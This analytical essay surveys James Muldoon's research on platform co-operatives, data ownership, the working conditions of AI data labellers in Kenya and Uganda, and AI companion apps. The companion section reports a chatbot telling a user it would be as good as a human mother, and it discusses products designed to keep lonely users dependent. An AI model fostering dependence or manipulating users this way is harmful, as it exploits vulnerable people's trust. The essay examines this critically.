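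It is also unclear how many users want to help run a platform. Each community would set its own rules, and Muldoon admits that moderation is a burden. He suggests that civil society groups could supply software to filter out the worst material, but members would still have to settle other disputes. In later work he cites Aaron Benanav, who writes on automation, for the view that people should act through associations of producers and consumers instead of voting on every detail. This saves most people time but leaves much of the power with those who take part, which was already a problem with Arendt's councils.

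Muldoon doesn't expect these proposals to end political conflict. When Ibrahim asked about polarisation, he said that a platform without shareholders would have less reason to promote outrageous posts, but that people with extreme opinions would still exist. He also suggested moderating content on principles like those of public broadcasters. That is hard to combine with letting communities write their own rules, since some will want rules that no public broadcaster would accept.

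Mahnič liked the book but questioned how much weight it gives to convenience. Muldoon limits decentralisation where it would destroy a service's main benefit, and Mahnič asks whether change requires giving up some of that benefit. Mahnič also wanted more on how surveillance and exploitation affect different groups differently, with fuller use of writers such as Ruha Benjamin and Safiya Noble. Muldoon calls Big Tech colonial in his introduction, and he warns that new owners would not automatically end racism or sexism, but his detailed proposals deal much more with ownership than with these inequalities.

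### Five food delivery co-operatives

Food delivery should be one of the easiest cases for the proposals in *Platform Socialism*, because the work is local, the equipment is mostly bicycles, and Muldoon recommends worker co-operatives for it. His project at Autonomy, completed before the book came out, is therefore a useful test of those proposals.

*Co-Designing a Food Delivery Platform Co-operative* (Muldoon, Siravo and Jones, 2020) is an application to Not-Equal, a publicly funded research network that offered pilot grants of up to £40,000. It proposed a study of CoopCycle and Mensakas, a co-operative in Barcelona. The researchers instead worked with five British co-operatives: CoopCycle groups in Manchester and Bristol, Chorlton Bike Deliveries, the York Collective and London's Doorstep Collective. The final report, *Co-Designing a Food Delivery Co-operative* (Muldoon, Jones and Siravo),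 does not explain the change.

CoopCycle and Co-operatives UK, the sector's national body, put the researchers in touch with the five co-operatives. The team interviewed members, collected figures on prices, riders and customers, and held a workshop on shared problems. At a second workshop, the co-operatives discussed what a newcomer would need to know, and they later commented on drafts of a practical guide.

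The result, Jones, Muldoon and Siravo's *How to Launch a Food Delivery Co-operative* (2021), describes the difficulties such a business faces. Margins are low, orders rise and fall sharply, and rivals with venture capital can sustain losses for years. About 80% of people in Britain who use delivery apps rarely or never switch between them. Customers mostly want cheap food delivered quickly, and only 17% of those surveyed thought it important to choose an ethical company.

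Delivery co-operatives have tight margins. Those the researchers spoke to charged restaurants 15% of an order on average, and customers £4 for delivery. On a £20 meal that comes to £7, which has to cover the rider, the dispatcher, insurance and all other costs. Deliveroo charged restaurants 25% to 35%. CoopCycle advised new co-operatives to charge 20% to 25% if they wanted to make a profit, so many were probably charging too little. But raising the fee would make them less attractive to restaurants. One co-operative found it profitable to serve a restaurant only from five to nine in the evening, Thursday to Sunday.

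These figures lend some support to Luxemburg's warning. If customers will not pay more and restaurants will not accept higher fees, the members have to make up the difference through their own wages or hours. Democratic control matters because it lets them decide how to share the loss, but they still have to bear it.

The evidence from CoopCycle is more encouraging. Its member co-operatives get the software free, pay the federation 2.5% of their turnover and have one vote each. Their riders must be members or employees, not independent contractors. Local groups run their own services on technology they govern together, which makes CoopCycle a working example of what Muldoon wants. *Democratising the platform economy*, an outside study of CoopCycle, Mensakas and two other European alternatives, found that they take workers' rights seriously but face important challenges.

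*Delivering Rights*, the project's policy paper (Jones, Muldoon and Siravo, 2021), proposed that public authorities help provide service stations for riders, dispatch areas, and places to rest and meet. The meeting places would give riders something like the factory gate where metalworkers had once elected their delegates. Islington Council gave a start-up grant to Wings, a London co-operative founded by Rich Mason, a former Deliveroo rider who had helped with the guide. Muldoon was to evaluate its six-month trial in the hope of persuading other councils to fund similar schemes, so he would not have been a neutral judge.

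Five small co-operatives are too few to show whether the model works, and the research was mainly meant to help them trade. The researchers did not measure whether members felt freer or earned more than Deliveroo riders. But their findings do show that changing who owns a platform does not solve its commercial problems. If co-operatives struggle where the work is local and the software is free, a democratic rival to Google would need far more political support than a guide for new businesses can provide.

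### The dispute over data ownership

Roberta Fischli has a less demanding plan, which she calls data-owning democracy. It develops John Rawls's idea of a property-owning democracy, in which institutions spread capital widely from the start and so have less need to redistribute income afterwards. Under Fischli's plan, citizens would jointly own the data from civic platforms such as neighbourhood sensors. They would also automatically receive copies of the data that companies collect about them, which they could sell, donate or pool in a data co-operative.

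Muldoon (2022), in *Data-owning democracy or digital socialism?*, agrees with much of Fischli's theory but thinks it leaves too much power with employers and investors. People who own their data may still have a boss who can order them about all day, and investors would still decide which technologies to build. Muldoon admits that workplace democracy is outside the theory's scope, so his first objection is more a reason to go beyond the theory than a criticism of it.

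His best objection is that one person's data is worth very little. General information about a person could sell for as little as $0.0005, and even detailed data on the most sought-after people rarely sells for more than a dollar. A co-operative selling the general data of 50,000 members would make $25 at the lowest price. Google can earn far more because it combines data from huge numbers of people and can show them advertisements on its search engine. The plan would also do little about Uber or Airbnb, which depend much less on advertising.

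Fischli's side can reasonably reply that spreading assets among many private owners may protect people from the state as well as from corporations, and that public ownership could concentrate power again. Muldoon answers that he wants co-operatives, cities and public bodies to own different services. But he also wants the public to control major investment, and he leaves open which institutions would do it, noting that socialists disagree about this.

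Muldoon acknowledges that Fischli's reforms could begin under capitalism, while his own plan requires social control of much of the wider economy. As he puts it, "there is no digital socialism without democratic socialism". He notes that opponents of employment rights for gig workers in California spent about $100 million on a referendum campaign, and he expects technology companies to fight even harder to keep their property. This is a strong reason for anyone who wants results soon to start with Fischli's plan, which Muldoon accepts could be a step towards his own.

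The two later worked together on an article about digital democracy, published in 2024. More recently, Muldoon has also publicly described platform socialism as a more gradual process. In *Democratizing Digital Life*, Matteo introduces a conversation with Muldoon as less about "capital R Revolution" than about the everyday politics of how people design their tools and whom those tools serve.

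## Fieldwork and interviews on AI workers and AI companions

### Fairwork

Muldoon did much of his research on AI workers with Fairwork, an Oxford Internet Institute project that scores companies on how they treat their workers. In *The Hidden Human Cost of AI*, Graham (2024) explained that he started Fairwork because technology companies' public image was so far from what their workers experience. Fairwork rates gig-work platforms as well as companies in the AI industry, so it suited Muldoon, who had recently written about delivery riders.

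Fairwork scores companies from zero to ten, with up to two points for each of its five principles, which cover pay, conditions, contracts, management and representation. A company earns a point only if the researchers can verify that it meets the standard, so a zero can mean missing evidence as well as bad treatment. The researchers show managers their early findings and give them a chance to make changes before the final score. By July 2024, they had scored almost 700 companies in 38 countries.

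In 2022, the researchers consulted internationally on a version of the principles for AI. The following year, Muldoon, Graham, Callum Cant and Funda Ustek Spilda tested them on Sama, a data company that had volunteered.

### Sama and "ethical AI"

Sama labels data for AI developers and at the time employed between 2,000 and 4,000 people in Kenya and Uganda. Leila Janah founded it in 2008 as a non-profit to reduce poverty by giving work to people who struggled to get formal jobs. It later became a for-profit company backed by venture capital, but still advertised living wages and an ethical supply chain.

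In *The poverty of ethical AI*, Muldoon, Cant and colleagues (2023) compared those claims with what they found at two centres in Nairobi and one in Gulu, in northern Uganda. They watched people work, read company documents and interviewed 46 workers and managers. A labeller typically worked from eight in the morning to six in the evening, with an hour of breaks. Software recorded whether she was working, idle or on another website. If she missed her target, her team leader might keep her for an extra hour without pay, or ask her to come in unpaid on Saturday.

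Sama's own staff had calculated that a living wage in Gulu was 819,495 Ugandan shillings a month, about $220. The lowest-paid Ugandan workers reported basic pay of 620,000 to 800,000 shillings. A senior manager said everyone reached the living wage once bonuses and benefits were included. Managers also said most employees had yearly contracts, but most of the workers interviewed had contracts of one or three months. Between projects, Sama put people "on the bench", waiting without pay, sometimes for months. Some workers said managers demanded sex in return for jobs and avoided paying maternity leave by not renewing pregnant women's contracts.

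Sama arranged most of the interviews in its own meeting rooms. Workers would normally be more guarded in that setting, so their complaints are more believable. The researchers also found current and former employees without the company's help, including some who had lost their contracts during attempts to form a union and may have been angrier than most. Payslips, which are harder to dispute than testimony, confirmed that some basic pay fell short. One worker made the serious allegation that "most" managers had girlfriends among the junior staff, but interviews cannot establish how common the abuse was.

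Interviews also cannot establish whether working at Sama left people better off, because nobody can observe what they would have earned otherwise. A randomised trial can estimate this, and researchers from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ran one from 2017 to 2020. They found that people who received training and a job at Sama earned 40% more on average than those who did not. Muldoon and colleagues report this result and accept that the work changed some people's lives. The result is compatible with their own findings, since workers can earn more than they would elsewhere and still fear losing their jobs every month.

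Their main conclusion is that suppliers competing for AI contracts risk losing business and disappointing their investors if they offer higher wages or longer contracts, because AI developers can move the work to another continent for a small saving. They expect conditions to worsen unless workers, campaigners or governments push for better ones.

Fairwork applied some of that pressure. Sama scored 0 out of 10 in August 2023 and 5 in December, after raising basic pay to the living wage, extending the standard contract to 12 months and dropping its screen-monitoring software. Some of the workers confirmed the changes. These are probably the most concrete improvements to come out of Muldoon's research, but the researchers were judging reforms they had prompted, only a few months after Sama introduced them. Sama also had unusually patient investors, so other suppliers might find it harder to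 make similar changes.

### Where data work happens

Journalists and academics often use "microwork" or "ghost work" for all the human labour behind AI. In *A typology of artificial intelligence data work* (2024), Muldoon, Cant and colleagues argue that these terms hide important differences in how companies organise this labour. They ask whether the workers are employees on site or self-employed people online, whether the AI developer runs the operation itself, and whether an outside supplier specialises in AI data.

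| Who organises the work | Self-employed people online | Employees on site |
|---|---|---|
| Outside company with many services | General platform, such as Amazon Mechanical Turk | General outsourcing centre |
| Outside company specialising in AI data | AI data platform, such as Appen | AI data outsourcing centre, such as Sama |
| The AI developer | Internal platform, such as Microsoft's UHRS | In-house staff |

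Besides labelling data, people collect it, select the most useful examples, check one another's labels and correct the finished system's mistakes. Specialist centres can handle several of these stages and send difficult cases back to the client. Sama's clients required at least 95% accuracy, and sometimes 98% or 99% for self-driving cars.

These differences affect what workers can do about their conditions. People on Mechanical Turk may never meet, but Sama's labellers share a building and could strike together, as metalworkers once could. Graham is less hopeful, because an employer can quickly move standardised work to another country. He may be right about simple tasks, but a centre that has spent months training people for a difficult project would be harder to replace, which gives its workers some power.

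Muldoon's East African evidence comes mainly from suppliers to American and European companies. In *Global data empires*, Wu, Muldoon and Xia (2025) compare this system with China's, looking at the state's role and at how companies outsource the work. They conclude that the two systems largely rely on separate infrastructure and labelling industries, so findings from Nairobi may not apply to labellers in China. Some of the problems do seem similar. A researcher writing for the ADM+S Centre, an Australian centre that studies automated decision-making, had interviewed ten data workers in China and Australia by August 2026, and found that insecure job markets and low social status had pushed young people into labelling.

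Labelling is also just one stage in the making and use of an AI system. *The politics of artificial intelligence supply chains* (Muldoon, Valdivia and Badger, 2026) uses ChatGPT as a case study and divides the supply chain into infrastructure, preparation, deployment and electronic waste. Data work belongs to preparation. Electronic waste includes the equipment that AI companies throw away, which a study of one workplace would miss.

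### *Feeding the Machine*

*Feeding the Machine* (Muldoon, Graham and Cant, 2024) brought this research to a general audience. It draws on more than ten years of fieldwork, including hundreds of interviews. Much of that fieldwork came from projects Graham had started before he worked with Muldoon.

The book presents each part of the industry through one person. The introduction follows an African content moderator who spends her days watching violent videos and grading how bad they are. The first chapter is about Anita, an annotator in Gulu who watches footage of drivers for signs that they are losing concentration. Later chapters introduce an engineer in London, a data centre technician, a warehouse worker, an investor and a labour organiser. A voice actor discovers that companies are selling AI copies of her voice made without her permission.

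Muldoon, Graham and Cant call AI an "extraction machine", meaning that the industry takes labour, creative work and natural resources from many places and turns them into profit for a few companies. They connect this extraction to colonialism, and point out that the cables carrying data between continents follow the routes of the old telegraph lines.

The metaphor of extraction shows that a chatbot depends on people its users never see, but it is less useful for explaining what is wrong in each case. The voice actor has lost control of her voice. Anita agreed to her job and may earn more than she could elsewhere, but she has little security and little say in how she works. A data centre may use a town's electricity without exploiting the few people it employs. Calling all of this extraction makes it easy to overlook that the actor needs control over her voice, while Anita needs a better contract.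 The book's chapters show these differences more clearly than the metaphor does.

The book's final chapter proposes five remedies: organising workers across borders, consumer pressure, regulation and international agreements, worker-run businesses, and changes to capitalism itself. Seaton (2026), in *Feeding the Machine*, a review for a Christian journal, found the book "eminently readable" and its suggestions well thought out, but felt that transforming society on this scale "seems like an enormous undertaking". This doubt is a mild version of the book's most serious difficulty, which is that when workers win higher wages, their employer's clients can go to another country, from Kenya to India, for example, and then from India to the Philippines.

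Graham's partial answer is that governments in rich countries should make AI companies responsible for their suppliers anywhere in the world. A company could then move the work but could not escape the rules without giving up a large market. Graham compares this to the campaigns against clothing sweatshops, though he admits they did not end sweatshops. The changes at Sama also show that modest improvements are possible without remaking the economy.

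### How much labour does AI need?

Muldoon has used the figure of 800 hours of labelling for each hour of driving footage, but this ratio makes sense only as an estimate for one demanding kind of work and is no longer a safe description of the industry. Drawing a rough box around a car is much quicker than tracing the edge of every object in a scene, and clients ask for both. Software has also taken over part of the job. By 2023, Sama was claiming that its tools made the work two to four times as efficient, and its competitor Cloudfactory was advertising labelling that was five times faster. If these sales claims were right, 800 hours would fall to between 160 and 400. Muldoon spoke only of "hundreds and thousands" of hours when he described the same work in Democracy Now!'s *Love Machines* (2026), an interview broadcast on 20 August.

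In the same interview, Nermeen Shaikh reminded him that he had once said data workers do 80% of the work on AI. He still thought the split was roughly 80 to 20, but added that "we don't have exact numbers". The figure comes from a 2019 industry report, available from Cloudfactory, which sells labelling services. Muldoon and colleagues cite the report for the share of project time spent collecting, organising and labelling data. Engineers do some of that work themselves, so the figure does not show that low-paid labellers do 80% of the work on AI.

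The size of the workforce is also uncertain. Muldoon says there are millions of data workers, while the sociologist Antonio Casilli told Democracy Now! that there are more than 160 million. Muldoon explained that they are hard to count because many have very short contracts and live in countries that do not collect this information.

The work is changing. Some people now wear cameras on their foreheads and film themselves doing everyday tasks so that developers can train robots. Companies have also advertised hundreds of thousands of openings for highly skilled AI tutors. An investigation for the Pulitzer Center found that these companies promise no work and use the people who sign up to show technology companies how large a workforce they can offer. The advertisements are therefore not good evidence that low-paid work is disappearing. GIZ's *Invisible Workers Visible Harms* (2026), a report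 from the German development agency, also describes data work as indispensable and undervalued. GIZ helped to fund the typology, so it is not a fully independent source. Muldoon's 2023 finding that the work is insecure seems to hold up better today than his numbers do.

### Present harms and future risks

Muldoon thinks that both utopian and doomsday talk about AI distracts people from the harm it does now. Promises that AI will end poverty and warnings that it will end humanity can both make Anita's contract seem trivial. Graham similarly says that "the real risks of AI are already right here in the present". Nothing in the August 2026 interview suggests that Muldoon has changed his mind. The presenters introduced his segment as a turn from future risks to present ones, and existential risk did not come up.

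Muldoon's observations in Kenya and Uganda are good evidence about pay and contracts, but not about whether a more capable system might deceive its developers or help someone make a weapon. A company can underpay its labellers and also build a system it cannot control. Anyone who says the real risks are the present ones therefore needs a separate argument about what more capable systems could do.

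His view is more persuasive as a claim about attention, because politicians have limited time and an AI company may be more comfortable discussing a hypothetical catastrophe than the wages its suppliers pay. But showing that one worry crowds out the other would require evidence about politicians and the public, which interviews with labellers don't provide.

The two kinds of risk also overlap. If an exhausted labeller misses a child in a street scene, a self-driving car may become more dangerous. Rules that open AI companies to outside inspection could help with both. In other cases, the risks need separate policies. For example, a 12-month contract for Anita would not make a powerful system easier to control.

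### *Love Machines* and *Cruel companionship*

Muldoon then turned to people who use chatbots as friends, partners, therapists or stand-ins for the dead. For *Love Machines* (Muldoon, 2026), he interviewed users, developers and the chatbots themselves. According to publicity for the podcast *How is Artificial Intelligence Transforming our Relationships*, he talked to hundreds of people and chatbots, including psychologists.

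Muldoon takes seriously what users get from relationships with AI companions. They can talk to a companion at three in the morning and bring up the same problem as often as they like. Some give theirs a name and a life story and regard it as a best friend or lover. Many others talk to ChatGPT or Claude about their lives and use the chatbot as a kind of coach.

The case that has attracted most attention is that of Lamar, who planned to adopt children and raise them with his AI girlfriend, Julia, while telling the adoption agency that he was single. He thought the world was not ready for their family. Muldoon also interviewed the chatbot, which replied that it would be as good as a human mother. The *Guardian* chose this story for its extract from the book, and Marlowe (2026) wrote about it in an *Irish Times* column, *Julia is kind, sweet and plans to raise two kids*.

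Lamar's account shows how far an attachment can go and how he explains it to himself, but he is clearly not a typical user. The chatbot's answers require even more caution because they are not a second person's account of the relationship. They are useful evidence of how the product responds to questions about motherhood.

In *Cruel companionship* (2025), Muldoon and Jul Jeonghyun Parke of the University of Toronto offer a theory of how companies profit from such attachments. They adapt the cultural theorist Lauren Berlant's idea of "cruel optimism", in which the thing people want gets in the way of their flourishing. A lonely man might pay each month for a companion that asks about his day and tells him it misses him. As he comes to rely on it, the company has a financial reason to keep him talking and little reason to help him need it less. They argue that the product promises intimacy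 but rules out a relationship in which each side responds freely to the other. They also criticise companies for designing companions around racial and gender stereotypes.

This resembles the domination Muldoon had described in delivery work. The company can change the companion's personality or shut it down, and the man has no say. But he could be dependent in this way and still be less lonely than before. The theory explains why a company might exploit him, but it doesn't establish how often companies do so or whether users end up worse off.

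The strongest challenge to Muldoon's account comes from research on that last question. Kate Devlin, a professor at King's College London and one of the first academics to study relationships with AI, told Katie Couric Media's *The Real Problem With AI Companions* that she had not seen a meaningful increase in isolation in her work. She had even seen companions help people seek out closer relationships with other humans. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) raises more concerns about the products but treats the proposed causes of harm as hypotheses for researchers to test. Lonely people may be more likely to download a companion, so loneliness among users would not show that the product caused it.

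Muldoon can accept all this and still object to the companies. A product that helps many of its users may also manipulate them, and a company could make it more manipulative once they depend on it. This is a good reason to regulate the design of companions, but it does not show that they harm people on average. Muldoon's interviews could not show that either, because they include no comparable group of people who did not use one.

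Interviews also cannot show how many people have companions. On Democracy Now!, Shaikh credited Muldoon with finding that four in five young people had interacted with one, but only a survey could produce that figure. The New Statesman's *People around the world are falling in love with AI* (2026) gives a figure of more than 100 million downloads of companion apps, but this does not measure how many people kept using them. The most useful figures come from research by the UK's AI Security Institute, which Dear cites in *Cuddling up to the computer*, a piece about the book. A third of the people in the institute's British sample had used AI for emotional support or social interaction, and nearly one in ten did so weekly.

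Muldoon now wants governments to ban minors from using these chatbots and to stop companies from designing them to be addictive or manipulative. The design rules follow fairly directly from his account of how the companies make money. The ban needs more evidence, because it would also take companions away from young people who benefit from them. He could reply that governments should not wait for years of trials before protecting children. He is also wary of how states might use such powers. He told Democracy Now! that China's stricter rules have led companies to withdraw products, but that they also require political censorship and monitoring private conversations for dissent.
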